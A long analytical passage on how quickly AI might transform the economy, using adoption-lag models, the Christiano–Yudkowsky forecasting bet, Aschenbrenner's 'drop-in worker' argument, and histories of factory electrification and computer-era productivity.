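Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding a bet that would test their views before AI transformed or ended the world. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records their forecasts of whether AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Christiano put the probability at 8 per cent and Yudkowsky put it at 16 or more. Yudkowsky won the bet, and Christiano had said that losing might raise his own probability of an abrupt takeoff from 30 per cent to 50.

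The result is weak evidence about economic growth, because few people had worked on automated proofs and the field had little commercial value. Christiano made a more relevant forecast, which is still open, in the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave a 25 per cent chance that automation would drive four consecutive years of world growth above 10 per cent before 2045.

### Whether slow growth is evidence of safety

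Slow growth is evidence of safety only if growth would probably speed up before a disaster. Suppose someone starts with a 10 per cent estimate that the point of no return will come within two years, and that growth would certainly be ordinary if no such danger were near. If Christiano is right, the chance of ordinary growth so close to disaster might be only 10 per cent, and seeing it would cut the estimated risk to about 1 per cent. If Yudkowsky is right, that chance might be 90 per cent, and the estimated risk would fall only to about 9 per cent. Giving the two views equal weight would put the risk at about 5 per cent.

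These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why slow growth is weak evidence of safety for anyone unsure which view is right. It is stronger evidence that AI has not yet transformed the economy.

How much warning economic growth gives of full automation depends heavily on the lag between developing AI and deploying it. In *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a set of slides on Davidson's takeoff model, the median doubling time for world output is 21 years a decade before AI reaches full automation, 8.4 years with five years to go and 2.4 years with two years to go. Growth would then give several years' warning, but the model has no deployment lag. With a five-year lag, output might be growing by only about 9 per cent a year when AI became able to do everything.

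### Four combinations

Capability and impact can each be sudden or gradual. History has an example of every pairing, though each depends on the measure.

| Capability | Impact | Case | Change in capability | Change in the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | Sudden | Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per kilogram jumped by about 7,000 years of progress | Within weeks, one bomber could destroy a city |
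| Sudden | Gradual | First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing jumped by 351 years of progress | Scheduled passenger aeroplanes crossed the North Atlantic only from 1939 |
| Gradual | Gradual | Steam power in Britain | Engines needed less and less coal over more than a century | The main gain in productivity came about 80 years after Watt's engine |
| Gradual | Sudden | Attacks of 11 September 2001 | Airliners had improved for decades | Nearly 3,000 people died in one day |

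Even nuclear weapons had a sudden impact only by some measures. The atomic bombs did not kill far more people per raid than the firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945, when American bombers killed around 100,000 people in a single night. But the Tokyo raid took nearly 300 bombers, while a single aircraft dropped the bomb on Hiroshima, so the destruction one aircraft could cause increased enormously. Nuclear weapons also changed who held power, because only the United States had them until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949.

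Nuclear weapons brought one of the twentieth century's largest changes in military power, but world output made no comparable jump, so a person following only economic statistics would have missed the change. Christiano accepts nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to his argument that a slightly worse technology has almost as much impact as a better one. They are a limited guide to AI, which has many more uses than a bomb.

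AI can also suddenly change one field without a visible effect on output. Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Yudkowsky said that it performed far better than researchers in the field had expected and that, unlike the first AlphaFold, it was good enough to start replacing other ways of finding those shapes. But he saw little effect on the wider world by 2021, because regulation, rather than design, was delaying new vaccines. Christiano, who did not know the field well, guessed that the program's value was small.

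## How delay smooths, postpones or stores up change

The lag between a capability and its effects can make change in the world either more gradual or more sudden than change in the technology. If people adopt a new capability gradually, a sudden jump in what AI can do has gradual effects. But AI might improve steadily for years while hardly anyone uses the improvements. If something then makes them much easier to use, the world can change abruptly. Simple mathematics shows when each happens. The numbers are illustrations, not estimates for AI.

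### A jump that adoption spreads out

Imagine a new AI system that can do a job no earlier system could do at all. Capability has jumped, and firms now take up the system along a logistic curve. Going from 10 to 90 per cent of firms takes

T = 2 ln 9 / r ≈ 4.4 / r

years, where r is the pace of adoption. At 10 per cent there is one user for every nine non-users, at 90 per cent there are nine users for every non-user, and this ratio grows by a factor of e^r each year. The curve is steepest at the halfway point, where use rises at a rate of r/4.

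If T is 20 years, r is about 0.22, and use rises by about 5.5 percentage points in the fastest year. If T is 2 years, r is about 2.2, and use rises by 50 points in the fastest year, from 25 to 75 per cent. The technology and its final number of users are the same in both cases.

The speed of adoption could matter a great deal to workers. In *Too fast to adjust*, the economist Eduardo Levy Yeyati (2026) models two transitions that automate the same amount of work and displace the same number of workers in total. Adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10 to 90 per cent of its eventual level in one, and 4.4 years in the other. The slower transition displaces 2.6 per cent of the workforce a year at its peak, which implies a peak of nearly 9 per cent a year for the faster one.

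In the main scenario, retraining programmes can handle at most 2.6 per cent of the workforce a year. The faster transition therefore creates a long queue, and some of those waiting give up on finding work. The share of displaced workers who leave the labour force for good rises from 8 to 26 per cent. Levy Yeyati set the 8 per cent figure to match data on displaced workers, while the 26 per cent figure comes from the model and depends on retraining capacity. The technology would have to raise labour productivity by at least 7.2 per cent to make up for the welfare lost in the faster transition.

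### Equal delays and varied delays

Slow adoption smooths a jump because people adopt at different times. Waiting alone doesn't smooth anything. The simplest model of delay comes from the economists Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*. If C is the technology available and A the technology in use, then

A(t) = C(t − w),

so people today use what was available w years ago. If capability jumps by 50 points in 2030 and everyone waits ten years, use jumps by 50 points in 2040. The delay has postponed the jump without making it any smaller.

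If a tenth of users adopt in each year from 2031 to 2040, the same 50-point jump becomes ten yearly rises of 5 points. The rise in any year equals the size of the jump multiplied by the share of users who adopt that year.

Delay spreads out adoption when each firm has to train its own staff and tidy its own records, because firms will finish at different times. If they all need the same regulator's approval, they may all be free to start on the same day. In that case, the delay gives everyone longer to prepare, but the change is just as abrupt.

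Delays seem to vary between lines of work. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, software developers widely adopted coding assistants within one to four years of their release. Healthcare AI that matches human diagnostic accuracy in research settings often needs another three to five years for approval, integration into clinics and training of doctors. A jump in general AI ability would probably reach programming and medicine in different years, which would make its effect on the whole economy more gradual.

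### How unused capability builds up

Nelson and Phelps thought a fixed delay unrealistic, partly because people should adopt faster when they have more to gain. In their second model, use catches up with capability at a speed proportional to the gap between them. Let C now be the percentage of some body of work that AI could do, and A the percentage that it does. Then

dA/dt = h(C − A),

where h is the yearly rate at which the gap closes. If capability stood still, the gap would halve in about 14 years with h at 0.05, and in about eight months with h at 1.

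Suppose C starts at zero and rises by 5 points a year, with h at 0.05. Use gains only a twentieth of the gap each year, so the gap widens. With A also starting at zero, the solution is

A(t) = 5t − (5/h)(1 − e^(−ht)).

After ten years AI could do 50 per cent of the work. The second term is 100 × (1 − e^(−0.5)), or about 39.3, so AI actually does about 50 − 39.3 = 10.7 per cent. That is 1.9 percentage points more than a year earlier.

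Something then makes AI much easier to adopt, and h rises to 1. Use immediately starts to grow twenty times as fast, because the same gap now closes at twenty times the old rate. As the gap shrinks, it approaches 5 points, the size at which use gains 5 points a year and just keeps pace with capability. One year after the change, the gap is

5 + (39.3 − 5) × e^(−1) ≈ 17.6 points.

Capability has meanwhile reached 55 per cent, so use is about 37 per cent.

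| Year | Work AI could do | Work AI does | Rise in use during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 45% | 8.8% | 1.7 points |
| 10 | 50% | 10.7% | 1.9 points |
| 11 | 55% | 37.4% | 26.7 points |
| 12 | 60% | 50.4% | 13.0 points |
| 13 | 65% | 58.3% | 7.9 points |

By AI Impacts' formula, the 27-point rise in use in year 11 is a jump of about 13 years of progress at the previous year's rate, although capability rose by the same 5 points as in every other year. If AI had stopped improving at the end of year 10, use would still have reached 35.5 per cent a year later, so about 25 of the 27 points came from capability that already existed.

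A burst like this needs both a wide gap and a large rise in h. If h had been 0.5 from the start, AI would have been doing 40 per cent of the work by year ten, and raising h to 1 would have added only about 8 points in the following year. If h had only doubled, from 0.05 to 0.1, use would have risen by 4 points.

Unused capability, the gap between what existing systems could do and what people use them for, can therefore store up change for later. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calls it a "capability overhang", according to *The AI Adoption Gap Isn't Technical. It's Human* (2026), a blog post by the technology services company WWT. The gap is easy to overestimate, because a model that passes a test may not be reliable enough for a particular firm. Part of it may also never close, if people don't want AI to do some of the work it could do.

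Faster progress tends to widen the gap between the best available technology and the technology in use. Nelson and Phelps show that when the best technology improves by a constant percentage each year, the technology in use eventually improves just as fast but stays behind by a fixed proportion, equal to the rate of progress divided by h. If h is 0.05, the best technology ends up 40 per cent ahead when progress is 2 per cent a year, and 200 per cent ahead when progress is 10 per cent a year.

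Fast progress may also give firms a reason to wait. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, the venture investor Gaurav Tewari (2026) models a firm that can install AI now, run a small trial, or do nothing until next year. Installing now brings immediate benefits, but the firm can't recover the cost, and its system will capture only part of later improvements. Suppose the system would capture 30 per cent of them, while a firm that waits has an 80 per cent chance of finding AI worth installing next year. Leaving aside what firms learn from experience, each extra unit of expected progress adds 0.8 units to the value of waiting and 0.3 to the value of installing now.

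Tewari calls this the "AI waiting paradox". Adopting early can still be the better choice if the immediate benefits are large or the system is easy to upgrade. The model also leaves out competition, which could push firms to move sooner. But if many firms are holding back for this reason, a system that was cheap to install and easy to replace would remove the reason for all of them at about the same time.

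### The sonic boom argument

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, suggested that AI's effects on the economy might arrive all at once, much as the sound waves from a supersonic aircraft pile up and reach a listener together. He expected AI to improve faster than firms could absorb it, until a system arrived that they could absorb with hardly any effort.

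Aschenbrenner compared GPT-4 to a clever new employee five minutes after arriving, who hasn't read the company's documents or met any colleagues. He thought such a model would be far more useful if it could take in a company's background information, work on a problem for weeks or months instead of minutes, and use a computer as a person does. It would then be a "drop-in remote worker", which a firm could take on like a new employee and leave to complete large projects alone.

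Systems short of that standard would require what Aschenbrenner called "schlep", the tedious work of changing workflows and building software around the AI. He thought this could plausibly take firms longer than developers would need to build the drop-in worker. If so, the drop-in worker would arrive while firms were still struggling to use the weaker systems, and the economic value of AI could rise in a "somewhat discontinuous" way.

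In the gap-closing model, the weaker systems raise C while h stays low, and the drop-in worker then raises h. If firms absorbed the weaker systems quickly, the gap would be small and there would be no boom. The argument depends on adoption being slow at first, so evidence that firms find today's AI hard to use does not refute it.

C and h are less separate in reality than in the model. The ability to work alone for weeks is itself a capability, so the system that made adoption easier would also be able to do more. Aschenbrenner expected "step-changes" in usefulness from improvements of this kind. A real boom might therefore combine a jump in capability with wider use of capability that already existed, though the calculation shows that the second could be enough to cause a boom.

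### What has happened with AI agents

The technical side of Aschenbrenner's forecast has done well. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Philipp Dubach, 2026), a review of the essay's predictions, credits it with anticipating reasoning models. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, are also in wide use. In a survey of 2,005 executives, 79 per cent said their organisations had agents in production (Mills, 2026, *Genpact Study Finds the Real AI Challenge Begins After Deployment*).

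So far this has not produced a general jump in economic value. The executives said that, on average, only 49 per cent of the AI projects they had funded over two years had delivered the expected value. On a stricter test, only 3 per cent of organisations say they have met their goals for productivity and savings from AI, according to Moore (2026), in *Gartner report finds just 3% of organizations say they've hit productivity*. Both figures are self-reported, and Genpact sells AI services. But company accounts also show little change. Peck (2026), in *AI's anti-change agents*, cites data from the investment firm Apollo showing flat revenue per worker and profit margins at large listed American companies, apart from the seven biggest technology firms.

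Firms that have adopted agents describe much the same schlep that Aschenbrenner predicted. Lazzaro (2026) found in *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons* that companies such as Adobe and Salesforce needed fewer, better-targeted agents and teams willing to redesign workflows from scratch. This fits the first half of the sonic boom argument, in which unused capability builds up. The second half remains untested because it depends on the drop-in workers Aschenbrenner expected by 2027, which could work like colleagues, and agents that need a redesigned workflow are not yet that.

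It also fits a less dramatic explanation, in which the main obstacles lie in organisations and a better agent would not remove them. In the Genpact survey, the obstacle executives named most often, at 46 per cent, was making use of the time AI had already saved.

Aschenbrenner has a good reply to this. If AI saves five employees a fifth of their time each, the firm has to rearrange their jobs before it gains anything, but if AI does one employee's whole job, the firm can save a salary or move that person elsewhere. A drop-in AI worker might therefore avoid the reorganization that weaker systems require.

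It would do less about liability. Peck reports that banks are holding back partly because they fear having to pay when an agent buys something a customer doesn't want with the customer's account. More reliable agents would make such mistakes less often, but they would also have more chances to make them if they acted more independently. In software engineering, by contrast, AI has clearly changed how people work.

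### Whether better technology is enough

The strongest reply to the sonic boom argument is that h depends on institutions as well as on the technology. In Nelson and Phelps's model, h rises with the education of those who decide whether to adopt, and their evidence was that better-educated American farmers took up new methods sooner. *The Deployment Wall* (2026), a study of AI in companies, draws on later research in which a superior technology in an unprepared organisation does worse than an inferior one in a prepared organisation.

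Institutions may even resist AI more as it gets better. Fooken, Kalay and Uyanik (2026), in *When Better Artificial Intelligence Widens the Adoption Gap in Health Care*, model doctors who earn a fee for each scan they review. Their gain from AI is

gain = savings from AI's help − profit per review × reviews lost to AI.

If AI saves doctors 0.25 per scan by helping with measurements, they benefit from it and support it. But if each review earns them a profit of 0.5, AI that replaces every review leaves them 0.25 per scan worse off, even if they keep the savings, so they turn to opposing it. If doctors can influence which uses of AI insurers pay for, better AI then widens the gap between how much AI is used and how much would be best for patients. In one of the paper's worked examples, adoption rises, falls and later recovers as AI improves.

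In 2020, American radiologists' professional bodies supported AI that assists radiologists but opposed AI that interprets scans without a doctor's confirmation, which matches this pattern. They said they opposed it because it might not perform reliably, and Fooken and colleagues do not attribute their position to money. The resistance is not universal. Medicare, the American public health insurer, pays for an AI eye examination that no doctor reviews. Danish hospital doctors receive salaries, so they lose no fee when AI reads a scan.

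A drop-in worker would be designed to replace whole jobs, so it might provoke more opposition than any earlier system. If h fell from 0.05 to 0.03 when such a system arrived in year ten, use would rise by 1.2 points the next year instead of 2.0. Aschenbrenner conceded part of this, writing that regulation or "societal choices" could easily slow AI's spread in medicine and law.

But institutions can also change quickly. Sarma and colleagues describe two camps of forecasters. One expects regulation, liability and reorganisation to delay adoption however capable AI becomes, and the other expects commercial and geopolitical competition to speed it up. Both could be right, at different times. A rule that keeps AI out of a profession for ten years lets unused capability build up, and a government under pressure from foreign rivals might then repeal the rule in a single vote. Pressure to adapt is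 already visible inside some companies. Peck quotes a recruiter who has seen firms replace 20 to 30 per cent of their senior executives for failing to adapt to AI.

Total use across the economy grows more gradually if h rises in different sectors at different times. Suppose the work in the earlier example divides into ten equal sectors, and h goes from 0.05 to 1 in one more sector each year, starting in year ten. The fastest year then adds about 10.5 points to total use, compared with 26.7 when every sector changes together. Use within each sector still jumps, and the jump is larger where people have waited longer. The first sector gains about 27 points in a year and the last gains about 41.

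## Why factories took decades to gain from electricity

Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and electric motors probably first ran factory machinery a year later. But American manufacturing didn't get most of the benefit until the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David made this delay famous with *Computer And Dynamo* (a dynamo is an electric generator) in 1989 and a shorter article the next year. He used it to explain why computers had not yet visibly raised productivity. Many writers, including Narayanan and Kapoor, now cite the same history as a reason to expect AI's effects to take decades.

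### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

In 1880, most factories ran all their machines from one steam engine or water wheel. It turned a "line shaft", a metal shaft about three inches thick that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of the floor. Leather belts linked the line shaft to shorter shafts, and more belts linked those to the machines (Devine 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*).

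Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shaft, regardless of the order of the work. Every shaft turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use, and turning the shafts took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. If the engine or a main shaft broke, a whole room or factory stopped.

At first, owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. At the Ponemah textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, a single motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms. The mill could now draw power from a dam upriver, but nothing changed on the factory floor.

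The next arrangement, group drive, gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. By 1892 General Electric had 43 motors running about 40 workshops at its plant in Schenectady, New York. A manager could stop one department while the rest kept working, or run one department overtime, and a breakdown stopped only one group of machines. Shafts no longer had to line up with a central engine, so factories could take new shapes. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built one with six wings at right angles to the main building.

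Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 per cent, but energy made up only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of production costs, so the saving came to less than 1 per cent of the total. An owner who saw electricity as a cheaper substitute for steam power therefore had little reason to switch quickly.

The larger gains came from unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor and the shafts are removed. Owners could place machines in the order of the work, so materials moved straight through the plant. Roofs no longer had to carry heavy shafts, which made lighter, single-storey buildings practical. Cranes could move through space that belts had filled, more light reached the floor, and a worker could stop one machine without disturbing the others. The US Government Printing Office fitted forty more presses into the same building. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker reported that output often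 rose by 20 or 30 per cent with the same floor space, machinery and workers, though these were manufacturers' own estimates.

Engineers were already debating unit drive in 1895, but Devine concludes that it became the usual arrangement only after the First World War. Nobody collected national figures on how factories distributed their power, so Devine inferred this date from technical journals, the design of machine tools and the growth of electric utilities.

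### The surge of the 1920s

Devine's figures show that motors spread and productivity rose at different times. The last two columns are indexes, with 1879 equal to 100.

| Year | Electric share of power for driving machinery | Output per hour of work | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | About 0.3% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | Under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
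| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Between 1899 and 1919, electric motors took over about half of all factory power, yet output per hour grew by only 1.2 per cent a year. Over the next ten years it grew by 5.6 per cent a year, and output per unit of capital, which had been falling for decades, rose by half. Most of the gain in productivity came after 1919, when the switch to electric motors was already about half complete.

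Growth in total factor productivity rose even more sharply. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, estimate that it grew 0.2 per cent a year in American manufacturing from 1909 to 1919 and 5.3 per cent a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which suggests causes that affected all of manufacturing rather than separate inventions in a few trades.

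Output per hour rose as much in the 1920s as it would have in about 45 years at the pace of the previous two decades. By AI Impacts' formula, that is 35 years of extra progress, though it came over a decade of steep growth rather than in a single jump. Some of the gain came from previously unused capability, since a few manufacturers were already running machines with individual motors before 1900. But the factories of the 1920s also relied on better motors, power stations and machine tools than anyone had in 1900.

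### Why owners waited

David and Wright attribute the slow start largely to old factories that still worked. Suppose a new factory costs 10,000 dollars a year in interest and wear, whether it runs on steam or electricity, and an electric one saves 6,000 dollars a year in running costs. Anyone who needs a new factory will choose electricity. But an owner whose steam factory has years of life left will keep it, because replacing it would cost 4,000 dollars a year more than it saved. Many owners added motors to their existing equipment, which left the old layout in place. One shoe factory in Maine was still turning line shafts with electricity in 1962.

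Cheap power also arrived late. Utilities could not send electricity long distances economically until they adopted alternating current, which they increasingly did after 1895. Steam turbines then made large power stations much cheaper, and became their main type of engine around 1917. In 1909 factories generated their own electricity for 64 per cent of their motor capacity, but by 1919 they were buying it for 57 per cent. David and Wright say that electrification gathered real momentum only after the inflation-adjusted price of bought power fell substantially between 1914 and 1917.

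At the start of the twentieth century, few people specialised in applying electric power, and the main question was whether a motor was big enough to replace the steam engine, according to the trade magazine Westinghouse Engineer (1950). Toolmakers had designed their machines for belts and pulleys. In 1904 several of the largest makers of lathes had adapted 30 per cent of their models for individual motors, and a 1928 textbook still described built-in motors as only a trend. The cheapest and simplest motors, which used alternating current, were also hard to run at different speeds. This mattered less as factories bought more specialised machines that needed only a narrow range of speeds.

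Laws and companies also had to change. Town and city governments regulated the early utilities, which made large networks harder to build. Political changes later shifted most of this control to state regulators. Investors could then finance holding companies that ran whole regional networks.

Some of these obstacles were consent bottlenecks, which exist because people must choose a technology, permit it or agree to its use. Owners chose to keep their steam engines, and governments chose how to regulate utilities. Others were physical bottlenecks, which depend on matter, energy, equipment or how long a process takes. A factory far from any power line could not buy cheap electricity even if its owner wanted it, and somebody had to design and build turbines and lines.

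Missing know-how also delayed the gains from electricity. Engineers needed years of trial and error, but a company could choose to spread what they had learned. In 1905 Detroit Edison announced that it would lend motors to manufacturers and do the engineering and installation for free.

The obstacles also affected one another, so it is hard to say how many years of delay each caused. Cheaper power made it worthwhile to scrap an old engine sooner, and more customers made it worthwhile to build a larger power station.

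### Evidence from individual factories

David and Devine worked mainly from national statistics and engineers' reports, because the US manufacturing census records of individual factories for these years have been destroyed. Damron used North Carolina state reports to follow 714 cotton mills between 1905 and 1926 in *Gains from factory electrification* (2025). The share of mills using electricity rose from 5 to 83 per cent over that time. Well-run mills might have been more productive and quicker to electrify, so Damron measured how each mill's productivity changed. Mills that electrified raised their output per worker by about 10 per cent relative to those that did not.

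The results support David's emphasis on redesign. Mills that ran entirely on electricity produced about 11 per cent more per worker than mills without it, while mills that combined it with steam or water produced only about 1 per cent more, which could easily be chance. This comparison is weaker than the previous one because it does not account for differences in management. Damron also found that additional machinery and power explained little of the gain, and inferred that most of it came from rearranging the mills, although the reports do not record where the machines stood.

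New cotton mills in North Carolina had no working equipment that their owners were reluctant to replace, though they still needed a power supply. After 1915, the great majority of them chose electricity. Of the 136 that entered the industry after 1919, only 19 did without it. Three of those 19 had bought an existing factory, and five were in towns where no other mill had electricity. By 1929, North Carolina's cotton mills bought 77 per cent of their power as electricity, compared with 41 per cent in the older industry of Massachusetts.

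Access to capital also affected whether firms adopted electricity. In other North Carolina industries, corporations were more likely to use it than partnerships or single owners, mainly because they had more capital. This is consistent with a shortage of finance holding back adoption, though firms that needed expensive equipment may also have been the ones that chose to incorporate.

### Whether redesign or the price of power caused the delay

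Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020) challenge David most directly. In *Powering Up Productivity*, they argue that factories gained quickly wherever electricity was cheap. They studied industries in large American urban counties from 1890 to 1940, comparing those that used a lot of power with those that used little within each county. They then checked whether the gap between the two groups grew faster in counties within 70 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant, where electricity tended to be cheaper.

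By 1900, being near a power plant had raised output per worker by about 4 per cent in industries that used a lot of power, relative to those that used little. The figure reached about 11 per cent by 1920 and stayed there until 1940. When Fiszbein and colleagues ignored location and compared industries across the whole country, the gains appeared only in 1930. They conclude that the long national delay occurred mainly because electricity was expensive or unavailable, not because production was hard to reorganise.

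The figure for 1900 is doubtful. It relies on a map of hydroelectric plants from 1912, some of which may not have been running in 1900. When Fiszbein and colleagues used only plants that existed in 1900, the results were much noisier, though they still showed gains by 1920. Also, less than 5 per cent of the country's factory power was electric in 1899, so for a gain of 4 per cent, electricity would have to have been far more common near the plants, or unusually valuable there. The result for 1920 is more convincing, and it still comes before most of the national surge.

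Fiszbein and colleagues accept that factories reorganised. Near hydroelectric plants, industries that used a lot of power soon had more capital per worker, and by 1910 they employed people in a wider range of occupations. One early success was a cotton mill in Columbia, South Carolina, which started running on seventeen large electric motors in 1894, although General Electric had to design them specially. Factories may therefore have needed to reorganise, as Damron's mills suggest, but this may not have taken decades once power was cheap.

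The dispute matters for AI. If reorganisation caused most of the delay, firms might take decades to gain from a new technology even if it reached all of them at a low price. If the supply of power was the main cause, firms might gain within years from a technology they could buy cheaply over existing networks. The evidence from electricity partly supports both views, though owners who had cheap power still gained little by adding motors to an old layout.

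### Britain and Japan

Britain's experience also suggests that the power supply mattered. Before the First World War, many small local companies supplied Britain's electricity. Parliament set up the Central Electricity Board only in 1926, and engineers built most of the national grid between 1929 and 1933. David and Wright report that total factor productivity in British manufacturing grew by 0.6 per cent a year before the war and 1.9 per cent a year from 1924 to 1937, with faster growth after 1929. Capital per unit of output fell in every group of industries, as it did in nearly every group in America.

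Britain started late, but by the end of the 1930s its factories used electric power about as widely as American ones. David and Wright argue that it caught up quickly because a country adopting a proven technology can skip many of the pioneer's mistakes. By 1930 Japan's factories had switched to electricity more completely than America's. Many small Japanese workshops had never used steam, so they went straight from hand tools to machines with small electric motors. Productivity growth in Japanese manufacturing peaked in the 1920s too, at 4.3 per cent a year, but was already 2.2 per cent in the previous decade.

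The length of the delay therefore depended on more than electricity itself. David stressed in *Computer And Dynamo* that the course of such transitions depends on circumstances and on earlier choices. His *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000) repeated that the necessary changes typically take decades, but warned that productivity gains are "neither assured" nor automatic. Firms can spend heavily on methods that turn out to be dead ends. The roughly forty years that American factories took cannot be used to predict how long other technologies will take.

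### Other causes of the surge

Electrification was one of several changes in American factories in the 1920s. Before the First World War, more than a million Europeans a year moved to the United States. The war interrupted immigration on this scale, and laws passed in 1921 and 1924 ended it. After 1920, industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to other prices, than they had been ten years earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and workers changed jobs less often. Ford's assembly-line methods were also spreading, as were new continuous processes in the chemical industry.

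David and Wright think the surge came from electrification and the new labour market together. Unit drive made it easier to reorganise jobs, and expensive labour gave employers a reason to do it. As evidence for electricity's part, they cite the fact that output per unit of capital rose more in the industries that electrified more. They also suggest that the war may have held back investment in new factories, so that some of the growth in the 1920s was catching up.

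High wages can't be the whole explanation either. Real labour costs in manufacturing rose about as fast in Britain as in America between 1913 and 1924, but productivity growth sped up far less in Britain. David and Wright suggest that American firms had more practice in adapting to high wages, and that American high schools were producing workers who could easily learn new routines. Britain also had other problems in the 1920s, including lost export markets and an overvalued pound, so the comparison can't isolate any one cause.

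A rough calculation from Damron's results suggests that the switch to electricity explains only a small part of the growth in American factory productivity between 1919 and 1929. Output per hour rose by 72 per cent over that period, while electric motors took over another 25 per cent of factory power. If the factories that switched raised their output per worker by 10 per cent, as the cotton mills did, the national average would rise by about 2.5 per cent. Damron's data imply a gain of about 25 per cent for a smaller set of factories in other industries, and applying that figure instead would raise the national average by about 6 per cent.

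This calculation leaves out the gains from moving already electrified factories from group drive to unit drive and the extra gains from designing new plants around individual motors, both of which could have been large. Studies that divide national growth among its sources find a larger contribution from electricity. According to Damron, David's 1990 article and a 2019 study by Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer attribute to it between a quarter and a half of the decade's growth in manufacturing's total factor productivity.

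## Computers and other technologies: how long the delay lasts and why

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". American companies had been buying computers for about thirty years by then, yet output per hour of work grew by only about 1.5 per cent a year from 1973 to 1995, roughly half as fast as in the previous quarter-century. Growth rose to nearly 3 per cent a year between 1995 and 2004, and many economists credited computers with much of the increase. It fell to around 1.3 per cent a year over the following decade.

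Productivity growth slowed in other countries too. After 2004 it fell in 27 of 32 members of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), according to slides by Syverson (2022), *The Productivity J-Curve*. In Australia it dropped from 2.2 per cent a year in 1995–2004 to 1.2 per cent in 2005–2021.

In 2000 David, who had compared computers with factory electricity, wrote that new technical and organisational developments would probably bring "a sustained surge" in productivity growth over the coming decades. But the surge already under way ended about four years later.

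### Why the gains from computers were hard to see

Some economists thought the statistics were missing real growth in output. Others thought people had expected too much of computers, or that the gains would come once firms had learned to use them. David argued that all three explanations were partly right, and that any general-purpose technology was likely to produce the same combination.

In *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, Crafts (2001) argued that the real puzzle was why economists had expected so much from computers so soon. He compared steam in Britain with electricity and information technology in America, and found that information technology was already making a relatively large contribution to growth before 1995. Steam's effect on yearly growth was modest by comparison.

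A technology can add a great deal to growth even as total growth falls. If computers add 0.7 percentage points a year, but growth from everything else drops from 2.8 to 0.8 per cent, total growth is 1.5 per cent. National figures alone cannot show whether growth is slow because computers contribute little or because growth from other sources has fallen.

Data on individual firms support the view that the gains took time. *Computing Productivity* (Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 2003) followed 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994. Over a single year, firms that bought more computers gained about as much output as the computers cost. Over five to seven years, the gains were up to five times as large. Brynjolfsson and Hitt concluded that firms were also investing in new ways of working, which took years to raise output. In earlier work with Timothy Bresnahan, they had found that computers were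 worth more to firms that also reorganised work and employed skilled staff. Good managers might make all of these changes and also raise output in other ways, so some of the gain may be due to management rather than computers.

David thought the personal computer had itself delayed reorganisation, because an office could put one on every desk and keep its old routines, much as factory owners had attached electric motors to their old shafts. Large companies earned more revenue from the machines, but the work changed less than it might have.

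Some of the reorganisation may have happened through new firms replacing old ones. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) reports that by 1998, American firms that had first hired workers in 1978 or later had 42 per cent of all payroll jobs, while employment at older firms had fallen by 5.7 million. New firms would have gained a large share over twenty years even without computers, so these totals are weak evidence that computers caused the change. Comparing industries is more useful. In those more exposed to automation, established firms had clearly lost ground by 1982, but the data are too imprecise to show whether new firms later made up for it.

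### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation costs money before it earns any, and official statistics miss much of what it creates. Statisticians count a firm's new computer as an investment, but when staff spend a month redesigning jobs or training one another, they count only the hours and not the improved organisation that results. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) shows that official figures therefore understate productivity growth in a technology's early years and overstate it later. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, like a letter J.

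Imagine an economy of 100 workers who each make one unit of goods a year. In years 2 and 3, ten of them stop making goods and redesign how the others work. Each year of redesign is an investment worth 10 units, and it adds 2 units to output in every later year.

| Year | Goods produced | Uncounted investment | Goods plus investment | Growth in measured productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 | – |
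| 2 | 90 | 10 | 100 | −10.0% |
| 3 | 92 | 10 | 102 | +2.2% |
| 4 | 104 | 0 | 104 | +13.0% |

Measured productivity falls by a tenth and later leaps by 13 per cent. Yet total output, including the investment, never falls and never grows by more than 2 per cent a year. The amount by which the statistics understate productivity growth in any year is

(rise in uncounted investment − rise in output from earlier uncounted investment) / last year's measured output.

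In year 2 this is 10/100, or 10 per cent. In year 4 it is (−10 − 2)/92, or about −13 per cent, so the statistics overstate growth by the entire apparent leap. Ten workers have gone back to making goods, and the economy is earning a return on investment that statisticians did not count. An apparent impact discontinuity in productivity could therefore partly result from how statisticians measure investment.

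Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that, after correcting for uncounted investment related to computer hardware and software, American total factor productivity was 15.9 per cent higher at the end of 2017 than official figures showed. They inferred the size of this investment from firms' stock market values. The estimate is uncertain because investors may also value a firm for its power to charge high prices.

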